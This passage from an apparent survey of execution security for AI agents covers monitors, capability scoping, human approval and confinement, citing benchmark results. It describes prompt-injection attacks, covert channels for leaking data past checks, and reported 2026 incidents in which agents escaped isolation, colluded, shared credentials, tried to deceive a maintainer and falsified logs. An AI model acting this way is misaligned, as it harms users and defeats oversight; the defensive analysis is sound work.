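After a monitor approves an action, something can change before the action takes effect. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two studies of this problem. One showed that a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click, and that attackers can exploit this in ten open-source browser agents.

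The other, *Mind the Gap* (2025), includes a countermeasure in which a model rewrites the user's request to tell the agent to act in a single step or to recheck the facts immediately before acting. This may prevent accidents, but it has the same weaknesses as any other instruction in a prompt.

For payments, a better answer is to make each approval valid for only one payment. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, use a signed, single-use token bound to a digest of the exact payment, much like the approvals in Maloyan and Namiot's gate. The component that sends the money checks the token again and refuses to send the payment if somebody has changed the recipient since the first check.

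Gong and colleagues ran 36 artificial attacks on three designs. The design with no independent check accepted all 36, the one that checked each payment beforehand but without such a token accepted 20, and their own accepted none. All three accepted the eight legitimate payments. The tests involved no language model, and Gong and colleagues say they expected rates of zero or one because the mechanisms are either mandatory or absent. The results are useful because they show that the code does what its designers intended, but they give little indication of how often real attacks would succeed.

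Sometimes an agent carries out other actions while a person is still deciding whether to approve one. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. When a model proposed two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, all five paused that one and carried out the other. For example, a model might propose paying the bill, which needs Alice's approval, and emailing the company to say that payment is on its way. Alice could then refuse the payment, but the email would already have been sent.

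In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on the LangGraph framework, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect before the approval decision. None of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval did. Khan also found that LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning after an approval, so a payment made earlier in that step happens twice. In all the frameworks tested, some actions took effect after the user had cancelled the run.

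Models don't often create the conditions for the first problem. In ten tasks designed to elicit those conditions, GPT-4o put an action that needed approval alongside another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. But an injected instruction could reliably produce the dangerous combination.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds each effect until someone decides whether to allow it. The gate also refuses duplicates and anything from a cancelled run. It added about a millisecond per change. Like every monitor here, it can check only the effects that reach it. The operating system can force network traffic through the gate, but the design doesn't cover other channels, such as files that two programs share.

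### One approved command, many effects

Approving the command "run build.sh" approves whatever that script contains when it runs. The script may start another program that deletes files or contacts a server. The agent may also have written the script shortly before running it. An exact record of the approved command doesn't reveal changes to the script, because the command stays the same.

Anderson's panel thought that a database that only answers queries could be made acceptably secure on a computer of the time, provided its users could not write programs, but that no commercial system was safe once they could. An assistant with only "read email" and "pay saved payee" is like the query-only database, since a designer can list everything it may do and check each item. Giving it a shell makes it like a system whose users can write programs.

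A list of forbidden commands can never be complete, because there are too many ways to produce the same effect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running the program Git does not stop another program from performing the same operations. That program's file and network operations remain visible, but they need a separate rule. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) concedes that an adversary can evade its own monitor, which matches patterns in the text of a call.

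*Tether* (2026) runs a command on a temporary copy of the files instead of trying to work out its meaning from the text. It watches the system calls and routes network requests through a local proxy. It then infers simpler actions from these, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy.

A monitor can check every action only if the program has no way to act around it. A sandbox is meant to ensure this by limiting what everything inside it can reach. *Kairos* (2026) puts the whole agent in a sandbox and places the monitor outside, where all input and output must pass through it. The monitor then covers scripts and compiled programs as well as declared tool calls. It can hold an effect until more of the task is visible, then release or cancel it. It must also notify the agent of a cancellation, or the agent will carry on as if, for example, a payment had gone through.

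A sandbox doesn't improve the decisions made inside it. If it allows a connection to the bank, every program in it can use that connection unless another mechanism distinguishes between them. Alice is therefore better off with a sandbox that has very few exits and a monitor at each one that can interpret what is leaving.

### What a proof covers

The third of Anderson's requirements seemed out of reach for a general operating system in 1972. The best-known success since then is seL4, a small kernel that controls access with capabilities. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, programs can't use the kernel to read or change data that their capabilities don't cover. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled kernel matches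 the C code.

This is much stronger evidence than a test in which every attack failed, because it covers every possible sequence of requests. But it rests on assumptions, including that the hardware behaves as the researchers modelled it. It also doesn't show whether somebody gave out the right capabilities. If Alice's assistant holds a capability to pay anyone, seL4 will let it pay the attacker.

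Monitors for agents have begun to use similar methods. Tether's developers verified its policy engine with Lean, a program for checking proofs. The core of *Agenra* (2026), also verified in Lean, checks each call and uses up the matching approval before the tool runs. The proof does not cover the code that carries calls to the core, the labels that record where data came from, the behaviour of the tools or the judgement of human reviewers, all of which must be trusted. For example, the core can confirm that Alice approved a payment but not that she was right to. Khan verified a mathematical model of his gate and then compared it with the real code on 12 million operations. The results always matched, but Khan calls this testing, not a proof about the code.

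None of these proofs covers the language model, and they don't need to, since a good monitor treats the model's output as an untrusted request. A bigger gap is that they don't show whether the policy is right. A proof can show that the monitor will refuse any payment above £100 or to an unlisted account, whatever the model outputs, but it can't show whether £100 is the right limit for a bill of £84.20. A fully verified monitor with that limit would still pay the £98.

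## Whether authority can be cut down to the task

A limit of £84.20 would have stopped the £98 payment, but Alice would have had to read the bill to set it, and that was the job she gave the assistant. This problem is common with least authority, because somebody has to work out what authority a task needs before the program does it.

An agent's authority can also be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the tools an agent can see, whether the current step calls for a tool, the values in the call, the data that comes back, and the rights a sub-agent receives. For example, an assistant whose only tool makes payments may still be able to pay anyone.

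*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines whether every task has a single smallest set of rights. Some tasks may not. Alice's assistant could find the amount due by reading the company's email or by logging in to her account on the company's website. Each method needs a right that the other doesn't, so somebody has to decide which right is safer to grant.

### Who could decide

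The agent itself is a poor choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents often picked a more powerful tool than they needed, each in more than 30% of cases. That leaves four candidates:

| Who decides | What they have to go on | How it fails | What could happen with Alice's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in advance | The tools and the usual jobs | One policy has to suit every user and task | The limit is £500 to any payee, because some customers pay rent |
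| The user | What she wants done | She may not know which permissions that takes, or may stop reading the requests | She approves "make payments" |
| A rule derived from the request | Which permissions cover each planned call | It can't tell whether the plan is a good one | It finds the narrowest payment permission, which covers any payee |
| A second model | The request and general knowledge | It guesses wrong, or an attacker's text misleads it | It allows any account, because the request didn't give one |

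Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, show how a developer's fixed policy can be too strict or too loose. They gave an agent 20 tasks with files and email on a Linux computer. Under a policy that forbade every change, the agent completed none, because every task required it to write something. Under a policy that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but the policy didn't stop it from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

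### Calculating the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule instead. It starts with the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, and treats scope B as at least as broad as scope A if B allows every call that A allows. Scope names aren't a reliable guide to which is broader. Google Calendar accepts more than one kind of scope for 24 of its 37 calls, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor set of scopes overall.

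The agent submits a plan, and a solver chooses the scopes:

```
x(v) = 1 if the agent gets scope v, otherwise 0
cost(v) = number of different calls that scope v allows

minimize      sum of cost(v) · x(v)
subject to    at least one chosen scope covers each planned call
```

The user then approves any scope the agent doesn't already have. A checker outside the model compares each call with the approved scopes and adds the real credentials only if the call passes. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, but deleting requires full Gmail access, so the user gets a new request and can refuse.

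Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications, and it added at most 7% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models scored 70–83% for optimality and open-source models scored 20–34%. The solver also found six existing connectors with more access than they needed. The evaluation covers permissions, delay and user effort, so it doesn't show how many attacks the system would stop.

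The solver can't make a permission narrower than the service offers. If Alice's bank has one scope for all payments, that scope permits the correct payment and both false ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's answer is the only best one.

Permissions can also last longer than the step that needed them. In MiniScope, a user can grant a permission for one operation, for the session or permanently, and the solver keeps earlier grants when it calculates new ones. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over a whole task. An assistant could pass every check and still hold a payment permission for hours after paying a bill.

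### A second model that reads only trusted text

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a separate model write a new policy for each request. This model receives the request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of the emails or files. It writes a condition for each tool, along with a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then enforces the conditions.

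For the request "respond to any urgent work emails", for example, the policy allowed messages from Alice to work addresses if the subject line contained "urgent", and it forbade deletion. An attacker can't influence such a policy through an email, because the model that writes it never reads any emails. But the policy is still a guess about what the user meant, and it would block a good reply whose subject line lacked the word "urgent".

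With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy. Some of the lost tasks involved steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. Conseca refused to forward the vulnerability emails in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had asked the agent to obey emails like the planted one. The test covered a single attack on an agent built with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

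Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, apply a similar idea to coding agents. In their system, CapScope, a model reads the developer's request and the list of file names before the agent can open any file, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code then turns the prediction into a fixed limit on the agent's authority. Any sub-agent the main agent starts gets only a share of what that limit allows.

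Suppose a developer wants a failing test fixed, and one sub-agent runs the tests while another edits the code. A test that an attacker has tampered with prints an official-looking message with instructions to replace a signing key in the source code, which would let the attacker forge logins. Fixing the failing test requires permission to edit source code, so a policy for the whole task has to allow the attacker's edit too. CapScope gives that permission only to the editing sub-agent, so the sub-agent that reads the attacker's message can't act on it.

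Bouras and colleagues tried five small Python repairs with injections in five places, three times each, for a total of 75 runs per design:

| Who gets which permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
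| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

Fitting the policy to the task prevented some attacks, but most of the improvement came with CapScope's division of authority among sub-agents. This suggests that the authority a task requires is often enough to carry out an attack, and that the designer also has to withhold that authority from any part of the system that reads untrusted text.

In two of the seven failed repairs, CapScope's ceiling was too narrow because the model that predicted the permissions had left out the right to edit the code. In two others, the test-running sub-agent found the correct fix, but it never reached the editor. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the main agent reads, so the injected text could influence which permissions the main agent requested for its sub-agents.

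These were small jobs with one inexpensive model, qwen3.5-flash. CapScope also doesn't control what an approved command does once it starts, and it allows search commands that can read files outside a sub-agent's share.

### Permissions that change during the task

Freezing the policy doesn't work for a request such as "do the jobs in this week's to-do email", because the agent can't know what the jobs are until it reads the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the policy after every tool result. A solver then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the rule is:

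```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    apply the change automatically
otherwise       ask for approval
```

So the set of allowed calls can shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool result could cause Progent to relax the policy during an update. The solver can catch that change, but whoever approves expansions still has to refuse it.

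Automatic narrowing can also cause harm. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay a new company, and neither she nor the bank has the account number:

```
P1    search for the company's email
P2    also pay any account, any amount             needs approval
P3    pay the account and amount in the email      automatic
```

If the bill is false, P3 allows payment only to the attacker's account. The solver accepts P3 because it is narrower than P2. Alice should have refused P2, but she couldn't get the bill paid without some permission to pay.

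On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed about the same. They configured Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so most of the protection in these tests came from the policies the model wrote. Attacks aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison on AgentDojo, Progent let more attacks through than AgentCap did.

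Authority may also need to shrink when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is queued when the market becomes unstable. The system reduces the agent's limits and gives them a new version number. The gateway then rejects the queued order because its approval has the old number. The limits can rise again later, but never above a ceiling set by a person. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading.

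### Opening a tool after a trusted fact

An agent can't call a tool that the surrounding software hasn't made available. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use this to delay access to dangerous tools. Their method is called RACG, and RiskGate is the benchmark they made to test it. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be true before the agent may use it. RACG plans a short, low-risk path to the goal and offers the agent only the tools for the next step:

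```
offer tool t if    t is next on the path
             and   t is low-risk, or its required facts are all established
```

For Alice's bill, the payment tool would stay closed until the system had recorded "payment confirmed". Only trusted software or an explicit action by the user may establish such a fact. If there is no trusted way to establish it, RACG keeps the tool closed and asks a person for help.

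RiskGate has 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks, 80 of which present the agent with a dangerous tool as a lure, one that it either doesn't need or isn't yet allowed to use. Iyer and Babu ran 240 injection attacks against a scripted agent that obeyed every injection it could. With all the tools available, every attack succeeded. With a filter that checked only whether a tool was next on the path, 25% succeeded. With RACG, none did, and the agent completed every task. With seven language models, 25% of attacks again succeeded with the path filter and none with RACG.

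Iyer and Babu then let the injections forge the authorization by writing the required fact into the system's record. The attack success rate with RACG rose from zero to 25%, the same as with the path filter alone, so the required facts no longer gave any protection.

The 25% figure reflects the 20 tasks out of 80 in which Iyer and Babu made a dangerous tool the shortest route to the goal, so it isn't an estimate of real risk. The forgery test is more useful because it shows that RACG depends on keeping trusted facts separate. That is hard even in the benchmark, where reading a file establishes approval to delete it. A real system shouldn't treat the two as equivalent.

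RACG also wouldn't fully protect Alice, because it doesn't limit the account or the amount after "payment confirmed" unlocks the payment tool. An assistant could get a genuine confirmation for £84.20 and then pay £98.

The five systems have very different evidence behind them:

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without → with | Completed tasks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten applications | Not measured | Not measured |
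| Conseca | 20 tasks, one planted email | No rate reported | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 |
| CapScope | 75 attacked repairs | 47 → 3 | 72 → 68 |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| RACG | RiskGate | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The tasks, models and attacks differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. RACG has the best numbers, but its evidence is probably the weakest because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves.

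### When harmless rights combine

As Gallo's example showed, an assistant that can both read Alice's mail and send messages can leak her private mail, which it could not do with either right alone. The same is true of an assistant that can read her mail and post on her street's message board.

A system that approves rights one at a time can't express this danger. If it accepts "read" and accepts "post", it accepts both. To forbid the combination, it has to check the whole set:

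```
{ }              allowed
{read}           allowed
{post}           allowed
{read, post}     refused
```

Noyan's design for companies, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a program that classifies the task, a ceiling on the rights of each role, and lists of forbidden combinations of rights. A dangerous combination may also be split between agents. If one agent can read customer files and another can publish, an attacker may need only a message between them to leak the files. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how permissions spread across a company's agents could combine, so that designers can find dangerous arrangements before anything runs.

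Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) offers a simple rule for such combinations. Until prompt injection can be detected reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

1. It processes untrustworthy input.
2. It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
3. It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

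Paying the bill needs all three, since the assistant reads an email from outside, has access to Alice's bank account and makes a payment. Alice could have one session read the bill and another pay it, but the payment would still depend on a number from the email, as with FIDES. Text saved in the assistant's memory could also pass between the sessions, as in a sleeper channel.

The rule's main advantage is that it is easy to apply, but it treats very different risks alike. An agent has the third property whether it can change the colour of Alice's calendar entries or empty her account.

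### Rights acquired along the way

An agent can also gain new rights by doing what it is allowed to do. Suppose Alice's assistant opens an online account with the electricity company to download her bill. Signing up is within its permissions, but the new login also lets the assistant change her tariff and set up a direct debit, which nobody decided it should be able to do.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computer. The price, the order and the receipt are all correct, but the provider delivers a login with administrator rights. A spending limit doesn't catch this, or an agent that creates four free helpers under different names when it was supposed to have one. Even after the agent gets a refund for a purchase, the login may still work.

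Their design puts anything new in quarantine:

1. The agent proposes a purchase or sign-up, and the system reserves any money or other resources it will use.
2. The system sends the request to the provider.
3. The system puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
4. The system checks the provider's records to find out what the new resource can actually do.
5. It activates the resource only if the agent's whole collection of rights would still be acceptable.

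Step 5 limits combinations of rights. For example, a policy can let an agent hold a right to read sensitive data or a right to publish, but not both. A policy can also count helpers by who controls them, so that new names don't get around the limit. If a policy accepts a collection of rights, it must still accept that collection after someone removes or narrows a right.

A limit on combining rights also has to cover rights the agent has given up. If an agent reads Alice's mail, gives up the right to read it and then gets the right to post, it never holds both rights at once, but it may still have the messages in its context. A rule about private data therefore also has to depend on what the agent has already read.

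Zhu and Wang's reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences in their tests and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, which used a tool that starts software containers, both legitimate cases worked and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. These tests check whether the code follows the design, but they give little evidence of how often real providers supply the information that step 4 requires. Zhu and Wang also audited documentation from five sources and found that no single unit contained everything needed to activate a resource safely.

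### Asking a person

All of these designs can fall back on human approval when the policy is too narrow. Zhu and colleagues describe the main ways existing products do this. Claude requests approval for every call to a custom tool server, while Codex requests it only for riskier actions, such as network access. Connectors for services like Gmail request it once, when the user sets them up. Agents that people build for themselves may never request it.

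Asking people to approve more actions gives them more chances to notice an attack, but it also gives them reason to stop reading the prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Progent required approval for only 6% of policy updates, but the agent may update its policy several times in one task.

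Studies of older software give reason to doubt that people will read permission requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and that only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from real browsers and found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings and 33% of Firefox's. The gap suggests that the design of the warning screen matters, although the two browsers had different users and some people may have read the warning before clicking through.

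Shi and colleagues tested Progent with manual approval, and no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. But they assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never let the payment tool send money to just anyone. The result shows what careful approval can achieve, but the test did not measure how often people are careful.

For Alice, a request to "make a payment" would be useless, because it describes the correct payment and both false ones equally well. A better screen would contain these lines:

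| Line on the screen | True bill | (a) Account changed | (b) Amount changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Account | Saved account for the electricity company | New account, never paid before | Saved account for the electricity company |
| Amount to pay | £84.20 | £84.20 | £98.00 |
| Where the details came from | Email received today | Email received today | Email received today |
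| Amount on the company's website | £84.20 | £84.20 | £84.20 |

Software outside the model must fill in these lines from the actual payment request. If the model wrote them, a misled model could describe the attacker's account as the electricity company's. The approval must then apply only to the payment shown on the screen.

Alice has a good chance of catching (a) from the second line if the bank has paid the company before. She can catch (b) only from the last line. But if the software can get the correct amount from the company, it can compare the two amounts and refuse the payment without asking her. Approval is more useful for things that only Alice knows, such as whether she meant to dispute the bill.

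### How narrow real tasks are

Those who doubt that authority can be fitted to a task in advance point to open-ended requests. An agent told to deal with today's email can't list the rights it needs until it has read the email, and by then an attacker's text may have influenced the list. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that useful agents need authority that can change, but that changes with greater consequences should be harder to make. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their system can't foresee what a task like "carry out the requests in my manager's email" will require.

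The case for limiting an agent's authority in advance is that most requests may need very little of it. Paying a bill takes one payment to one company, and a coding agent can usually fix a bug by changing a few files. Shi and colleagues found that even a policy written once, from the request alone, lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo, because many requests stated clear goals. CapScope completed only four fewer repairs out of 75 than an unrestricted agent, and only two of its seven failures came from a limit on its authority that was too strict.

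Both arguments are sound, and the disagreement is about how common each kind of task is. The benchmarks can't settle that because researchers wrote the tasks, often starting from the available tools, and a task written that way tends to fit the tools neatly. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic requests because few real ones are public and collecting them raises privacy concerns.

A better test would use requests that people have made to real assistants, with their consent. For each one, the system would fix a set of rights G before the agent read anything untrusted. The agent would then do the job in a sandbox with broader access, and researchers would record the set U of rights that it used in a successful run:

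```
missing rights    U − G    the agent couldn't have finished this way
excess rights     G − U    an attacker could have used these too
```

If the rights granted in advance covered the rights used for most requests, with few left over, advance scoping would work for most tasks. Frequent missing rights would be evidence against it. Researchers would also have to test other ways of doing each task, since a task that used a missing right might have been possible without it. They should also weight excess rights by the harm they allow, because one spare right to pay anyone matters more than fifty spare rights to read the weather.

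The same study could measure approval by mixing false requests in with real ones and recording how many of the false ones users refused. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongful refusals, user effort and delay as well as attacks stopped. A system that asks Alice about every tenth payment could be safer than one that asks about all of them, if she reads the screen when it appears.

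## When the agent itself chooses the wrong action

In Hardy's story, a customer causes the harm through the compiler. An agent can also choose a harmful action without an outsider's involvement, because the model misjudges the situation or pursues its task in a way nobody approved. In Vuppala's dashboard test, for example, the assistant tried to grant the access itself even though nobody had attacked it.

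Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that a program can harm its user without getting access to anything it shouldn't. It may do the job wrongly, or it may leak the data the user gave it. He saw no general technical remedy for a program that does the job wrongly, short of certifying it, but the user can at least see the wrong result, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

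### Paying the bill twice

Suppose the electricity bill is genuine and there is no attacker. The assistant pays £84.20 at 10:02. The bank's confirmation is slow to arrive, so the model treats the payment as failed and makes the same request again at 10:04. Agent software can also duplicate a payment when the model has made no mistake. Khan found that LangGraph repeated a payment when it restarted an interrupted step.

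Suppose also that Alice has marked the company's emails as trusted, since a strict provenance rule would otherwise have stopped the first payment too.

| Check | First payment | Second payment | What limits any further payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: the assistant may pay from this account | allowed | allowed | The account balance |
| Provenance: every input is trusted | allowed | allowed | The account balance |
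| Capability: the electricity company only, up to £100 each time, before 10:10 | allowed | allowed | The deadline, and the money can go only to the company |
| Capability: the same, but for one payment | allowed | refused | Nothing more can go out |

The provenance rule allows the second payment because its causal inputs (Alice's request, the company's email and the record of the first attempt) are all trusted. The mistake came from the model's reasoning. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would have caught it if Alice had approved the payment by hand, because each approval works only once. But an action with only trusted inputs doesn't need approval.

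Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a general version of this. If two tasks involve the same people with the same permissions, and the same two actions are authorized in both but a different one is right for each, then a rule that considers only who influenced an action and what they may do can't choose correctly in both. If Alice's payment had really failed, trying again would be right, but the people and permissions would be the same as when it succeeded.

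The bank can tell these cases apart by checking whether it has already paid, and the single-payment capability makes it check. The limit works whether the assistant repeats the request because of a slow confirmation, a programming error or a deliberate plan. Miller and Shapiro similarly argue that if the Unix program cat held only the two open files it needs, people could more easily work out what it could do through malice or a bug.

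The third row of the table shows that a capability prevents the double payment only if it limits the number of payments. An OAuth token with the same limit would work just as well. The limit fails if the assistant can get a new capability whenever it reports a failure, so whoever issues a replacement must first check whether the bank has already paid. The limit also doesn't stop the assistant from using its one payment on a bill that Alice meant to dispute.

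### Access that was too wide and isolation that failed

In two incidents in July 2026, agents took harmful actions without an outside attacker. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls one an authority failure, in which agents misused access they already had, and the other a containment failure, in which agents defeated the controls around them.

The authority failure happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents reached the internet without breaking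 out of their sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access so they could download tools.

A narrower grant would probably have prevented much of this, because downloading tools doesn't require the right to post messages or create accounts. AISI says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it is now building finer controls on network access, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run.

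OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in the company's own cybersecurity tests got past controls that should have cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

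In this case, the designers' policy was already narrow. It gave many of these agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. Writing the same policy as an access-control list or a set of capabilities wouldn't have helped by itself, because the agents bypassed the components that were supposed to enforce it.

Neither incident shows how often an ordinary assistant would misbehave. Both tests asked models to break into computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards off. Of AISI's 19 cases, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity. Mistakes in the setup sometimes led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, although some agents behaved this way even when they had the right instructions. AISI also can't say when the agents understood their actions were real. METR's investigators had six days on site and relied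 heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the records.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This matters for identity-based control, which relies on logs to establish who did what. It also weakens Lampson's point that bad work leaves evidence, which holds only if the program can't alter the evidence. If Alice's assistant pays twice, the bank's statement is better proof than the assistant's own log.

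### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's confinement problem is how to run a program so that it can't pass its user's data to anyone else. The program doesn't have to be trustworthy or even to work properly under these restrictions, as long as it can't leak. He proposed several rules:

1. **No memory.** The program keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise it could collect data and hand it over later.
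2. **Total isolation.** The program calls no other program. This rule is enough to prevent leaks, but it is impractical because even opening a file involves a call to the operating system.
3. **Transitivity.** As a more practical alternative to total isolation, the program may call others if each of them is either trusted or confined too.
4. **Masking.** The user determines everything the program puts into a channel that outsiders can observe.

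Transitivity is a problem for most assistants. If the language model runs on a provider's computers, the assistant sends the provider every email the model reads. Alice can't confine the provider, so she has to trust it. Miller and Shapiro's method of confinement doesn't help here, because it works for a program that Alice starts herself in an environment she controls, but not for a service already running somewhere else.

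Lampson illustrated masking with the bill that a program's owner sends to its user. The owner gets a copy, so the program can hide data in the total. A payment can carry data in the same way. With a limit of £100, the assistant can choose any of 10,000 amounts from £0.01 to £100.00, one for each possible four-digit PIN. Anyone who can see the electricity company's incoming payments could read the PIN from the amount.

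If the bank instead takes the amount from the company's own records, the assistant can't hide information in it. But the assistant still decides when to pay, and its choice among the 600 seconds in a ten-minute window can carry about nine bits.

### Boebert's objection and the reply

Boebert's 1984 attack, in which a secret escapes through a capability left in public memory, was aimed at a military rule for confining secrets. A program may read only material at or below its clearance, and may write only to places at or above it, so information can move up but never down. As Miller and colleagues present the argument, a trusted issuer gives each program exactly the capabilities that the rule permits. With one sub-agent for public material and another for confidential files, these would be:

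| | Public memory | Confidential memory |
|---|---|---|
| Public sub-agent | read, write | write |
| Confidential sub-agent | read | read, write |

The issuer gave the confidential sub-agent no right to write to public memory, but the confidential sub-agent gains that right by reading the capability that the public sub-agent left there. It can now copy secrets into public memory, even though the issuer made no mistake and nobody forged anything. Later writers cited this argument as proof that capability systems can't confine programs.

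Miller and colleagues respond by using separate capabilities for moving data and for moving other capabilities. Between the two levels, the issuer grants only the kind that moves data. The public sub-agent can still store its capability in public memory, but the confidential one can read only data there, so it never obtains the capability. The repaired system still uses only capabilities, as Boebert's definition requires. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that such separate controls are enough to enforce both confinement and the military rule.

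There is also practical evidence that capability systems can confine programs. Karger called the inability to solve the confinement problem a major weakness of these systems, but later in the same work he acknowledged that KeyKOS does confine programs.

This answer is convincing for kernels and programming languages, but not for network tokens such as macaroons, which are ordinary data. Login credentials have the same weakness, and according to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face breach exploited it by sharing working credentials with one another.

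Binding each token to a key adds an identity check to a capability system, so a token that a sub-agent passes on is useless without the key. The key has to be inaccessible to the model, because otherwise the sub-agent could pass it on too.

### What a permitted read can reveal

Lampson showed that a program can leak information by reading files. The military rule allows a confidential program to read public material because reading seems to send nothing out, but some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. On those systems, a program that may only read can signal to a partner by opening a file or leaving it closed. The partner tries to write to the file and learns one bit from whether the attempt succeeds.

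Lampson also described covert channels, which pass information through something not intended for communication, such as how busy the computer is. One program can vary how much computing it does, and another can measure the resulting change in speed.

Reading over a network is even less private, because every read sends a request to somebody's server. If Alice's assistant may read her mail and open any of 1,024 pages on a website, its choice of page can reveal up to ten bits about her mail to the site's owner. A policy that forbids an agent from holding both "read mail" and "post" wouldn't prevent this unless it also treated opening a web page as posting.

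In the OpenAI incident, the agents exchanged messages through a shared service meant to supply them with software. METR notes that the minimal permissions for installing software were enough for this. Least authority therefore wouldn't have closed this channel, since the agents needed those permissions for their work. The service itself would have had to prevent them from passing messages to each other.

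Designers can fix a channel once they know about it. For the file signal, Lampson suggested giving the reading program its own copy, so that its reading has no effect on the writer. But he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The seL4 kernel's developers, for example, had to forbid several features between separated parts of a system to prove that information can't leak between them through the kernel's ordinary operations. In some cases, even deleting a capability had an effect that the other side could observe.

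Where designers can't close a channel, Lampson suggested limiting how much information it can carry. According to a guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's security criteria required covert-channel analysis for systems in classes B2 to A1. The guide covers how to find channels, determine their bandwidth and handle them. A low limit gives less protection against an agent that runs all day. At one bit per second, the agent could leak a 2,000-character email in about four and a half hours.

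Miller and Shapiro deliberately leave covert channels out of their model. When they show that a capability system confines a program, they mean that the program can't send anything out through the references it holds.

### Agents that work together

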